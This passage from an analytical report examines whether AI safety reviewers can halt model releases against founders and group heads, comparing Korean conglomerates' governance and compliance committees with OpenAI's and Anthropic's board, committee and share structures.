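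One of the November moves will make Ha Beom-jong head of the Management Development Institute, the company that houses LG AI Research. Ha, a senior colleague of Koo's, ran management support at LG Corp. and appears on its board. He will also lead the task force that handles audits and management reviews for the group, so a safety reviewer who took a complaint about LG AI Research to the group's auditors would be taking it to the head of the institute. He might investigate it more thoroughly because he knows the institute well, but he would not be independent of it.

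SK and Samsung have offices that coordinate their affiliates. SK's affiliates belong to the SUPEX Council, which sets common strategy. Chey Chang-won, a cousin of SK chairman Chey Tae-won, took over the council in December 2023. Samsung closed its group-wide Future Strategy Office in 2017 during a bribery scandal. A smaller business support team inside Samsung Electronics took over some of its work, and the company made that team permanent in November 2025. Shareholders do not elect these offices, and an affiliate would have no reason to mention them in its safety framework.

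Many group heads direct affiliates without joining their boards. 권's *대기업 89곳 중 85곳에 오너 일가 등기임원…407명 경영 참여* (2026) reports that a survey by the research institute CEO Score found that the heads of 24 of the 89 groups, including Samsung's, were not registered directors of any affiliate at the end of April 2026. In some of these groups, the head's children sat on the important boards instead. Chey became chairman of SK Telecom in 2022 to help its move into AI but did not take a board seat. Korean law can hold people liable as directors if they use their influence to instruct a director. As in China, however, somebody has to sue and prove that the instruction was given.

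Share-based pay also gives the group some hold on executives. Samsung Electronics made no new share-pay agreements in 2024, then signed 317 with its executives in 2025, more than half of the total 김 counts across 15 groups. Executives receive the shares only if they meet conditions on performance or length of service, so a safety executive who resigned or was removed over a release could forfeit them.

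### Who decides after a refusal at an affiliate

LG has published the clearest account of who judges its models. According to LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), an AI Ethics Committee made up of the unit's own executives makes the final decision on ethical questions. An AI Ethics Office runs the impact assessments, which covered about 60 projects in 2025 and found 219 potential risks. A task force of safety, model and service staff works on the safeguards. At group level, LG has an AI Council linked to the group's chief technology or digital officers, and a working group of affiliates' ethics officers that meets every quarter.

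The committee's power to make the final decision is a strength, and it meets section 1's first condition for a refusal. But the committee members work for the managers whose projects they judge, and the published results list risks that LG found and dealt with but no refused projects. The description of the committee also does not cover what happens if LG Corp. disagrees with it.

LG's largest AI decisions have gone up to its chairman, Koo. EXAONE was the first project that LG AI Research wanted to start, and the unit's co-head, Lim Woohyung, remembers presenting the plan in person to Koo and the management team. Asia Economy's *Developed "Exaone 1.0" Just Two Years After Launch* attributes the go-ahead to Koo's "bold decision", though a friendly profile may exaggerate his part. Approving a research project is also different from overriding a safety objection, and these accounts don't show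 Koo doing the latter. Still, a unit that asks the group head for permission to start a project would probably ask him before abandoning a flagship launch.

In a hypothetical case, the failed chemical-weapons test from section 1 happens at a wholly owned affiliate whose safety committee can overrule its chief executive. On 22 May the committee refuses the 1 June release, and the chief executive accepts the decision. But two other affiliates have built products on the model, and the group head wants them on sale in June. On 23 May the holding company, as sole shareholder, replaces the affiliate's directors. The new chief executive appoints new committee members, who approve the release on 25 May, and the launch goes ahead on time. By contrast, the refusal at the founder's company in section 1 delayed the release by eleven days.

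At a listed affiliate where the holding company owns 30% and outside shareholders own 70%, the same group head could not remove any director without other shareholders' votes. The board could keep its seats until the next annual meeting and maintain its refusal for the six weeks the engineers need. The outside shareholders' stake would protect the refusal even though they did not know about it. I think the group head would more likely telephone the chief executive than fight the board. The chief executive would then ask the committee to reconsider, and its members would know about the November appointments.

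A group can also bypass a review committee, because the committee has power only over the company that created it. If a sister affiliate already has a copy of the model, that affiliate's chief executive can release it without breaking any of the first company's rules. For a refusal to bind the whole group, the holding company would have to sign it. Samsung and Kakao have each set up an outside compliance committee that covers several affiliates, which is closer to a group-wide check, though neither was created to review AI models.

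SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics do not seem to have published an equally clear account of who would settle a dispute between their AI reviewers and their chief executives.

### Founders at Naver and Kakao

Naver and Kakao, South Korea's two large internet companies, became business groups during their founders' careers. The Commission treats both founders as group heads, and its figures do not clearly separate them from the families that control older conglomerates. Kakao's controlling family directly holds 0.47% of its group, close to the 0.40% that SK's family holds in its own group.

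Kakao resembles a small conglomerate. Its founder, Kim Beom-su, and his investment company held about 24% of Kakao at the end of 2024, just under the 25% needed to elect directors without other shareholders' votes. He left the board in 2022, but until March 2025 he jointly chaired the council that coordinates Kakao's affiliates. Kakao trains its Kanana models itself, so Kim and his investment company hold their stake directly in the developer. Under the AI safety initiative Kakao announced in 2024, risks go from a safety team to a company-wide risk committee and then to top decision-makers.

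Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, has far fewer votes, with less than 4% of Naver's shares at the end of 2024. Naver Cloud, which develops the HyperCLOVA X models, is a wholly owned subsidiary, so whoever controls Naver's board has full control of the developer, as at LG. But Lee cannot choose that board with his own shares. His influence comes from his standing as founder and his role as board chair, which he resumed in March 2025.

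Naver's 2024 safety framework also sends disputes further up than LG's does. A research and policy centre raises concerns about a model, a working group on risk decides which of them go to the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. A reviewer who refused a release at Naver could therefore appeal to the directors, whom Lee chairs. They might defer to him, since he built the company and most of them owe their seats to a slate that he supported or accepted. But to replace them, he would need votes from other shareholders, who hold more than nine-tenths of the shares.

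## Korean committees built to stand up to a group head

The Korean groups Samsung and Kakao have set up outside committees to check how their leaders behave, and South Korea's parliament has rewritten the rules for electing directors. These changes are the closest available test of whether a reviewer can restrain a group head, though nobody designed them for AI.

### A committee recommended by a court

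The Samsung Compliance Committee grew out of a criminal trial. Lee Jae-yong, the group head, was charged with bribing President Park Geun-hye for help in inheriting control of Samsung. An appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, suspended for four. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seoul High Court after ruling that the bribes came to 8.6 billion won, not 3.6 billion, according to KED Global. At the retrial, the High Court recommended that Samsung set up a committee to oversee its compliance with the law. Daum News' *Lee Jae-yong's sentence punishes illegal familial succession among chaebol firms* called the recommendation unusual. The court also indicated that it would consider the committee's work when sentencing Lee.

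Samsung launched the committee on 5 February 2020. Lee had reason to satisfy it, since its success might keep him out of prison. In March, the committee asked him to apologise for the group's conduct over the succession and trade unions. He apologised publicly on 6 May, promising to end Samsung's policy against unions and not to hand control to his children.

These seem to be the largest concessions the committee has obtained. Unions have grown since then, and by February 2026 one was close to representing a majority of staff at Samsung Electronics (박, 2026, *삼성 준감위 4기 출범… 그룹 컨트롤타워 재건 과제*). The committee is not solely responsible for this growth, because the company's first union dates from 2018. Nobody can test the promise about Lee's children until he gives up control.

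On 18 January 2021, the High Court sentenced Lee to two years and six months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The judges viewed his sincerity positively but refused to reduce the sentence because the new compliance system did not meet their standard for effectiveness, according to Asia Economy's *Court Sentences Vice Chairman Lee Jae-yong to Prison*.

The committee's most notable failing concerned a second case against Lee, about a merger that had helped him take over the group. Asia Economy's *Court Detaining Lee Jae-yong Imposes Tasks on Samsung Compliance Committee* reported that the court criticised the committee for not investigating it. The Supreme Court upheld Lee's acquittal in that case in 2025, so the committee did not miss a proven crime, but it had not examined the open matter that most concerned the group head. CGTN (2021) reported that the presiding judge still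 hoped people would one day see the committee as a milestone.

The sentence also removed the committee's main leverage, because Lee could no longer win a lighter sentence by cooperating. He met the committee in May 2020, October 2020 and October 2021, but not again until November 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-yong Holds Four Meetings with Compliance Committee, Emphasizes Transparent Management* (2025).

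### Members and powers of Samsung's committee

The committee has six outside members and one inside member. Lee Chan-hee, a former president of the Korean Bar Association, has chaired it since 2022 and will serve until February 2028. The inside member, Han Seung-hwan, heads a Samsung welfare foundation and used to run Samsung companies. Two outside members joined in February 2026: a former vice minister who specialises in labour and women's policy, and a professor of management.

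The committee covers eight affiliates, including Samsung Electronics, which develops the Gauss models, and the IT services company Samsung SDS. The affiliates' boards appoint the members for two-year terms, according to ZDNet Korea's *삼성 준감위 4기 출범…이찬희 위원장 연임·삼성E&A 가입* (2026). Samsung SDS's board made one such appointment in March 2025, at the same meeting where it appointed the chief executive, according to the minutes summarised on the company's *Corporate Governance* page. The chief executive of one affiliate would struggle to fill the committee with allies, because the other boards also vote on its members, but a group head with influence over all eight boards would find it easier.

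Samsung describes the committee's job as monitoring the affiliates and recommending improvements. It met 26 times between April 2025 and March 2026, counting decisions made in writing, according to 머니투데이's *삼성 준감위, 노동 전문가 영입* (2026). Affiliates send it some plans before their boards consider them, and it can open a review itself if it sees a legal problem.

When reporters asked about Samsung's investment plans in July 2026, Lee Chan-hee said the compliance committee checks whether a plan stays within the law and takes no part in specific business judgments (아이뉴스24, *삼성 준감위장 "정책·기업 운영은 국민 바라보고 해야"*, 2026). By that definition, the committee would review a model release only if the release might break the law.

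### Unfinished business at Samsung

The committee has had less success in changing how Samsung is run. When Lee Chan-hee became chair in 2022, he promised to recommend better governance. The committee had not finished this work when its third term began two years later, or when its fourth began in 2026.

The first of Lee Chan-hee's two main requests is for Lee Jae-yong to become a registered director of Samsung Electronics again. Lee Jae-yong's last term on the board ended in October 2019, and in early 2026 he was the only head of the four largest groups without a board seat. Returning would subject him to a shareholder vote and a director's legal duties. In February 2026, Lee Chan-hee again said that this would be desirable but admitted that the committee had never formally recommended it, according to ZDNet Korea. The agenda for the shareholders' meeting that March did not include it.

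His other request is for a new "control tower", a central office to coordinate the affiliates. Asia Economy's *Lee Chan-hee "Need for Corporate Governance Improvement for Responsible Management"* reported the request in 2024, when he argued that Samsung needed more focused decisions. The request is odd coming from this committee, because critics at the bribery trial had complained that nobody adequately supervised the group's existing coordinating office. A stronger office might be easier to supervise if Samsung acknowledged it openly, but it would also make it easier for the group head to direct the affiliates.

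When Samsung made its business support team permanent in November 2025, Lee Chan-hee said that how the team operated mattered more than its name and that the committee would watch it closely, according to Asia Economy's *Operations Matter More Than the Name for the Business Support Office*. The committee does not seem to have published its findings.

The committee has begun to discuss AI. In November 2026, about 80 committee members, staff and compliance officers from affiliates attended a workshop on compliance in the AI era. *삼성준법감시위원회, AI 시대 준법경영 대응 방안 논의* (황, 2026) describes a lecture on the misuse of AI tools and access to information, and talks by compliance staff from Samsung SDS and Samsung Electronics. The programme dealt with companies' use of AI, and the account does not mention a review of any Samsung model.

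### Kakao's promise from its largest shareholder

Kakao created its Compliance and Trust Committee in late 2023, while authorities were investigating whether it had manipulated the share price of SM Entertainment, a K-pop company, during a takeover contest. As at Samsung, an outside body was set up while the group head, in this case the founder Kim Beom-su, was in legal danger. A trial court acquitted Kim in October 2025. Kakao said at the launch that the committee is based on agreements with the affiliates and resolutions by their boards.

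Kim said he would respect the committee's decisions and use his position as largest shareholder to hold subsidiaries to account if they ignored them. Samsung's committee seems to lack such a promise. But the promise does not help if Kim himself disagrees with the committee, and the affiliates' boards could not enforce it against him.

Kakao's priorities shifted in January 2026, when the council that coordinates its affiliates announced a smaller structure and faster decisions, and converted its own compliance function into a "Supervisor" role (Kakao, *Reforming the CA Consultative Body Structure*, 2026). The outside committee continued its work, and in June it discussed stronger AI governance with about 30 representatives of Kakao and its affiliates (Kim, *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management*, 2026). That discussion comes closer to AI safety than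 anything in Samsung's programme, but it does not show that the committee can hold back one of Kakao's Kanana models.

### How rarely outside directors object

Korean boards also contain outside directors, whom the law now calls independent directors. The Fair Trade Commission found that in the year to May 2025, the boards of companies in large groups passed 9,581 of the 9,618 items they considered, or 99.62%, exactly as proposed. Asia Economy's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless... Responsible Management Still Distant for Major Conglomerates* (2025) reported that the share of items rejected or changed was the lowest in five years. Attendance by outside directors was between 96% and 98%, so absence does not explain the result.

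Asia Economy's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* found a similar pattern in 2026. Boards rejected or postponed eight of 2,929 items because of dissent. The survey reported one explanation, that companies do not submit controversial items. If so, some proposals are dropped before a vote, and directors may have more influence than the votes suggest. A safety reviewer who refused to approve a release could benefit from that private influence if directors knew about the refusal, but they might not know if the company never put the release on the agenda.

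Outside directors can also fail to check management at companies without a controlling shareholder. *내부 평가 ‘최고점’ 86%… 금융 회장님 견제 못 하는 사외이사* (서 and 황, 2026) reports that outside directors at South Korea's eight largest financial groups dissented once in 6,100 board and committee votes in 2025. Yet KB, Shinhan and Hana, three of the largest, have widely dispersed shareholders. The chief executives of some groups had former professors or fellow alumni on their boards. In internal assessments for 2024 and 2025, 68 of 79 outside directors received the top grade, based partly on marks from employees of the company they were supposed to oversee.

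The government proposes to keep chief executives of financial companies out of the committees that nominate independent directors, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to curb incumbents' influence over CEO selection process* (2026). That would reduce a chief executive's influence over appointments but would not limit a controlling shareholder's votes.

### What the Commercial Act amendments changed

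Parliament has amended the Commercial Act in three rounds, partly to make directors less dependent on controlling shareholders. The table gives the main rules in close paraphrase.

| Subject | Rule after the amendments | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty (Article 382-3) | Directors must perform their duties faithfully for the company and its shareholders, protect the interests of shareholders as a whole, and treat all shareholders' interests fairly | 22 July 2025 |
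| 3% voting cap (Article 542-12) | When shareholders elect or dismiss an audit committee member of a large listed company, the largest shareholder and related parties together may vote no more than 3% of the voting shares | 23 July 2026 |
| Cumulative voting (Article 542-7) | Listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won may no longer exclude it through their articles of association | 10 September 2026 |
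| Audit committee seats | Shareholders of these companies must elect at least two members separately from the other directors, up from one | 10 September 2026 |
| Treasury shares | Companies must generally cancel shares they buy back within a year | 2026 |

The 3% cap used to apply to each shareholder separately when the candidate was an outside director, so five conglomerate affiliates with large stakes in a company could together cast up to 15%. The law now treats them as one bloc that can vote 3% in total. At Samsung Electronics, the bloc holds 20% of the ordinary shares but can vote only 3% in these elections.

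The wider duty gives directors a legal reason to resist a group head who favours one affiliate at another's expense. It helps a safety reviewer less, because one director could argue that an accident would harm all shareholders while another could argue that a delay would harm them.

The treasury-share rule prevents another defensive tactic. Treasury shares carry no votes while the company holds them, but it can sell them to a friendly investor, who can then vote with the group head. Cancelling the shares removes that option without reducing the group head's existing share of the votes.

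About eight in ten listed companies had changed how their boards operated, according to a survey one year after the new duty took effect (황, 2026, *'상법 개정 1년' 상장사 10곳 중 8곳 이사회 운영방식 바꿨다*). *이사회 독립성 강화* (세계일보, 2026) reports that independent directors now chair the boards of 8 of Samsung's 16 main listed affiliates, 15 of SK's 18 and 11 of LG's 12. Koo Kwang-mo gave up the chair of LG Corp.'s board to a law professor in March 2026 but remains the group's chairman. An unnamed business source told the newspaper that an independent board can protect a company against lawsuits, which is a different aim from challenging the group head.

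### One election under the new rules

Suppose a listed company has 100 million voting shares and five open board seats. Holders of 80 million shares vote. The group head's bloc holds 30 million of these, and holders of another 34 million follow management. Some investment funds hold the remaining 16 million, a fifth of the votes cast, and want a director who will support the safety team.

In an ordinary election for five seats, management wins every seat by 64 million votes to 16 million. Under cumulative voting, each share carries five votes, so the funds have 80 million and give them all to one candidate. Management and its supporters have 320 million. If they split these evenly among five candidates, each gets 64 million, so the funds' candidate finishes first and management wins the other four seats.

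The funds should not try for two seats, because splitting their votes would give each candidate only 40 million and both would lose. To be sure of *k* seats out of *n*, a group needs more than *k*/(*n* + 1) of the votes cast, so the result depends heavily on how many seats are open at once.

| Seats open at one meeting | Votes needed to be sure of one seat | Seats for a 20% minority | Seats for a 40% minority |
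|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 16.7% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | More than 25% | None | 1 |
| 2 | More than 33.3% | None | 1 |
| 1 | More than 50% | None | None |

Management can weaken cumulative voting by cutting the number of directors or by staggering their terms so that few seats come up each year. Amar Gill, head of the Asian Corporate Governance Association, lists board-size caps and staggered boards among the practical obstacles to minority influence, according to The Korea Times' *Korea emerges as regional leader in corporate governance reform* (2026). In the year to May 2025, before the rule became mandatory, only one company in the Commission's figures used cumulative voting to appoint a director: Korea Zinc, which was in a takeover battle. Since November 2026, regulators have required listed companies to explain board changes that could affect cumulative voting, according to Park's *Korea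 tightens corporate governance disclosure rules to strengthen shareholder protections* (2026).

The 3% cap helps the funds in a separate vote for an audit committee seat. The bloc can cast 3 million votes instead of 30 million, so if no other holder exceeds 3%, the total falls to 53 million. The funds need more than 26.5 million votes to win, so they must persuade holders of about 10.5 million shares to vote against management. Without the cap, they would have to persuade holders of 24 million.

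Two such victories would give the funds a majority on a three-member audit committee, but only half the seats on a four-member committee like Kia's. Before the second amendment took effect, 332 large listed companies had on the whole shrunk their boards and added audit committee members, according to 이데일리's *상법 2차 개정 시행 앞두고…대기업 이사회 ↓감사위원 ↑* (2026). These changes may have ordinary explanations, but both would weaken minority directors.

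A Korean audit committee can demand reports, investigate, and demand that a director stop an act that breaks the law or the company's articles and threatens the company with irreparable damage. That is close to the power a safety reviewer needs, but it does not cover a lawful release that the reviewer considers reckless. The rules for electing these committees do not apply to Naver Cloud, which, like LG's institute, is wholly owned.

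Opponents think minority directors will do harm even if the rules work as intended. Choi Jun-sun, an emeritus law professor, told a parliamentary hearing in July 2025 that mandatory cumulative voting would turn boards into battlegrounds for rival shareholders and encourage cuts in research to pay higher dividends.

### Who answers for safety under the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places its duties on the company as an "AI business operator" and does not specify which director, officer or committee must answer for a model's safety. Under Article 32, a company whose AI system exceeds a threshold for training compute must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister.

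Article 34 of Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or loan decisions, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. A 2025 draft of the enforcement decree would have made them publish the supervisor's name and contact details. But the supervisor oversees a particular system, and the Act gives them no power to refuse its release. Article 28 allows but does not require companies to set up ethics committees, so it is weaker than the Chinese rule.

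South Korea's parliament has given privacy officers protections that the AI Basic Act does not give AI safety officers. The privacy law requires organisations that handle personal data to appoint a privacy officer, let that officer work independently and not penalise them without just cause.

### What a safety committee could take from the compliance committees

The compliance committees could stop a sister company from releasing its copy of a model that has been refused release. If every affiliate's board signed the same agreement, as the eight Samsung boards did, a refusal could cover them all. Outside members would also have careers that do not depend on the group. For example, Kwon Ik-hwan, a former chief prosecutor on Samsung's committee, became chair of the board of Hanwha, another conglomerate, in October 2026.

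The committees' subject matter transfers less well to AI safety. A bribe or an illegal share deal breaks an existing law, and investigators can look for payments and messages afterwards. A reviewer who refuses to approve a model has to judge harm that has not yet happened, often from tests that executives can dispute. Samsung's committee members know law, labour and management, but a safety committee would need people who can interpret those tests.

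In the chemical-weapons example, the test fails twelve days before the planned release. A committee that makes a decision roughly every two weeks, as Samsung's does, might act in time. But its chair would first have to treat the release as a compliance matter, and the committee could then only recommend a delay to the board that helped appoint it.

The incentives also differ. Lee apologised when a court was about to sentence him, and Kim promised to obey his committee during an investigation. A model release normally faces no comparable outside decision, since the AI Basic Act does not require companies to get approval first. The Samsung case also suggests that such leverage works only while the outside decision is pending.

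A draft Fair Trade Commission rule, which 김 reported in November 2026, shows how a committee could keep its leverage. It covers the monitors who check whether merging companies obey the Commission's conditions. The company would appoint the monitors, but the Commission would have to approve both the appointments and the pay. The monitors could demand documents, inspect premises and report regularly to the Commission, which could order the company to dismiss a monitor with a conflict of interest.

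Under this rule, a group head could not quietly appoint loyal monitors or reward them with extra pay. The draft rule would have monitors check conditions that the Commission had already set, so they would not have to decide whether a merger was safe. An AI version would need a regulator to set release conditions, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, before monitors could report violations.

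## Whether a US AI company's board can overrule its chief executive

Directors at a founder's company or a wholly owned Korean affiliate can lose their seats for backing a safety reviewer. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to remove that threat, and neither lets its chief executive or any single investor choose most of the directors. Both companies are registered in Delaware, where the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so a reviewer who persuades the board should prevail even if the chief executive disagrees. But when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023, most of them lost their seats within a week.

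### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its directors chose their own successors and had no duty to earn profits for investors. On 17 November, four of the six voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

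Altman returned as chief executive five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, and from venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

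No court or shareholder vote reversed the dismissal. The directors had the legal right to replace the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for the replacement. Many employees held equity in a company valued at more than $80 billion, and its collapse would have made that equity worthless. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could plausibly have rebuilt the company in-house. The directors had also published only a short explanation, so the staff had little to weigh against their potential losses.

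Later accounts disagree about how much safety had to do with Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. The summary attributed the decision to a loss of trust and ruled out product safety concerns as a cause. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people most affected. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, and two of the new directors oversaw the review, so the summary partly reflects the view of the side that prevailed.

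Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and then signed the staff letter. In October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

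If Toner is right, the board lacked the reliable information that any safety reviewer needs. Sutskever's testimony suggests that friendships on the board can protect even a chief executive who has almost no votes. But the 2023 dismissal is an imperfect test, because the directors weren't refusing to approve a particular model. A six-week delay would hurt employees far less than losing their chief executive, and a board that could show them a failed test might keep their support. If the chief executive released the model anyway, however, dismissal would be the board's last resort, and OpenAI's directors now know that it can turn employees against them.

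### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee independent of management. The Decoder listed four members: Zico Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. None of them worked for OpenAI. Senior managers were to brief them on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee could delay a release "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could act alone.

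The committee's position became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the equity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it also kept the power to name and remove the company's directors, so a charity, rather than a founder, has more control than its share of the equity. Under conditions that OpenAI accepted from Delaware's attorney general, the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can require safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. None of the Chinese or Korean developers seems to have published an equally clear power to refuse a release.

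Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let the restructuring go ahead. The group considers the most important to be a requirement in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. In an earlier assessment, the group noted that these questions include everything the committee does.

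The mission clause protects directors who hold back a profitable model, because investors cannot complain that the directors should have put profit first. The clause doesn't settle whether releasing the model is good for humanity. Altman could argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, and a director could accept that argument in good faith without mentioning revenue.

Under a second condition, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had one year to comply, until late October 2026. It must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

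When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit and company boards were almost identical, and Altman sat on both. If the nonprofit has only the two separate directors the condition requires, most of the people who could dismiss a company director for ignoring the committee are company directors themselves. They could also vote to replace the committee's members.

Suppose the chemical-weapons test from the first section fails at OpenAI. The head of safety takes the result to the committee, which halts the release on 22 May. Altman can't replace the committee by calling a shareholders' meeting, the way the founder with 60% of the votes could replace the board. He would have to persuade the nonprofit's directors, who chose the committee, and changing the committee's powers would probably require notice to the attorney general. The engineers would very likely get their six weeks. The arrangement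 is more vulnerable earlier in the process, because the committee depends on management's briefings and can't halt a release over a result that nobody shows it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with a structure that divides control between its founders and a trust. It had described the structure in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public.

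| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors, with a single share | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
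| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Like the partnerships Liang Wenfeng uses at DeepSeek, the founders' share carries power that does not depend on how much money its holders have in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that new share issues cannot dilute that power and that the founders keep it even if they give away 98% of their shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

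The pledge would widen the gap between the founders' ownership and their control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives each founder's Class A holding as of 30 September, and these total about 1.70 billion shares, including some options and shares held by proxy. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. The founders therefore have roughly a tenth of the economic interest, but they hold at least 50.1% of the general votes. Giving away 80% of their shares would cut their economic interest to about 2% without changing the votes attached to Class F.

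No single founder controls these votes the way Liang controls his company's. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* says any four can decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, therefore need two more founders to win a vote, and the other five could outvote them. If no majority forms, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes the founders as united since they left OpenAI in 2020, so a split may be unlikely.

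The founders' majority doesn't let them choose most of the board, because the trust elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the seats. Suppose four of seven directors are Class T, and they uphold a refusal against the other three. The founders could replace only those three, so the chief executive would have to win over one of the four or persuade the trustees to replace them.

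The trustees do not run the company. NDTV Profit explains that they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and can act only through the directors they elect. Four of the trust's five seats are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve;
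- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. Such trustees might choose conscientious directors but might have no view of their own on whether a failed test justifies a delay.

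### Who can take away the trust's power

The trust protects a safety reviewer only as long as it keeps its share or the rights attached to it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways of changing the original arrangement. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. As a safeguard against trustees who misused their position, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

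*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focused on the last route, since investors with enough votes could remove the check meant to restrain them. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, withdrew a different worry, that large shareholders could control the trustees through their right to enforce the trust agreement. Its writer had heard, but not verified, that this right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules.

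Anthropic has since rewritten its share structure. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, reports that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would explain why employees have a separate class of shares that votes on a few matters and has no economic rights. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on changes that harm its special rights, so any way to bypass the trustees has to be in the share's terms from the start.

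The size of the required majority makes a great difference. Suppose a change needed a fraction θ of the general votes and the founders cast their 50.1% for it. They would also need the following fraction of the Class A votes:

(θ − 0.501) / 0.499.

Under a two-thirds requirement, the founders would need 33% of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves. Under an 85% requirement, they would need 70%. If the rule counts employees' votes separately, the outcome depends on whether the staff trust the founders more than the trustees. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023, and over 90% sided with the chief executive.

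TIME reports that after Altman's return, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. In one respect his case is strong, because directors who dismissed Amodei would have been appointed by trustees who hold no shares. But if Mowshowitz is right, a coalition like the one that defeated OpenAI's board could win legally at Anthropic, because staff could vote instead of having to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

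### Anthropic's safety committee and the controlled-company exemption

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which does not describe any power to hold back a model. Under Delaware law, a board committee generally has the powers that the board delegates to it, and the board can take them back. Unless Anthropic's charter gives the committee more power, a board majority, which the trust elects, could overrule the committee's refusal to release a model.

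Nasdaq normally requires the directors who choose board candidates to be independent. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

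The exemption gives the president a say in choosing board candidates, although the trust still elects the Class T directors. Anthropic has not used it to weaken its other committees. Financial Express reports that only independent directors, who also make up a majority of the board, sit on the audit and compensation committees. A safety reviewer could therefore appeal to independent directors, but the board's chair is the chief executive's sister and works under him.

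The founders will eventually lose their share. According to Libnanews, Anthropic takes it back without payment once fewer than three of the seven founders have been eligible for 90 days in a row and another 450 days have passed. The board will then be divided into three groups serving three-year terms. Delaware law generally allows shareholders to remove directors on such a board only for serious cause, so a new majority shareholder would need two annual elections to win most of the seats that the trust does not fill. Directors in those seats would be better protected from a future controlling shareholder than they now are from the founders.

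### Founders at Meta and SpaceX

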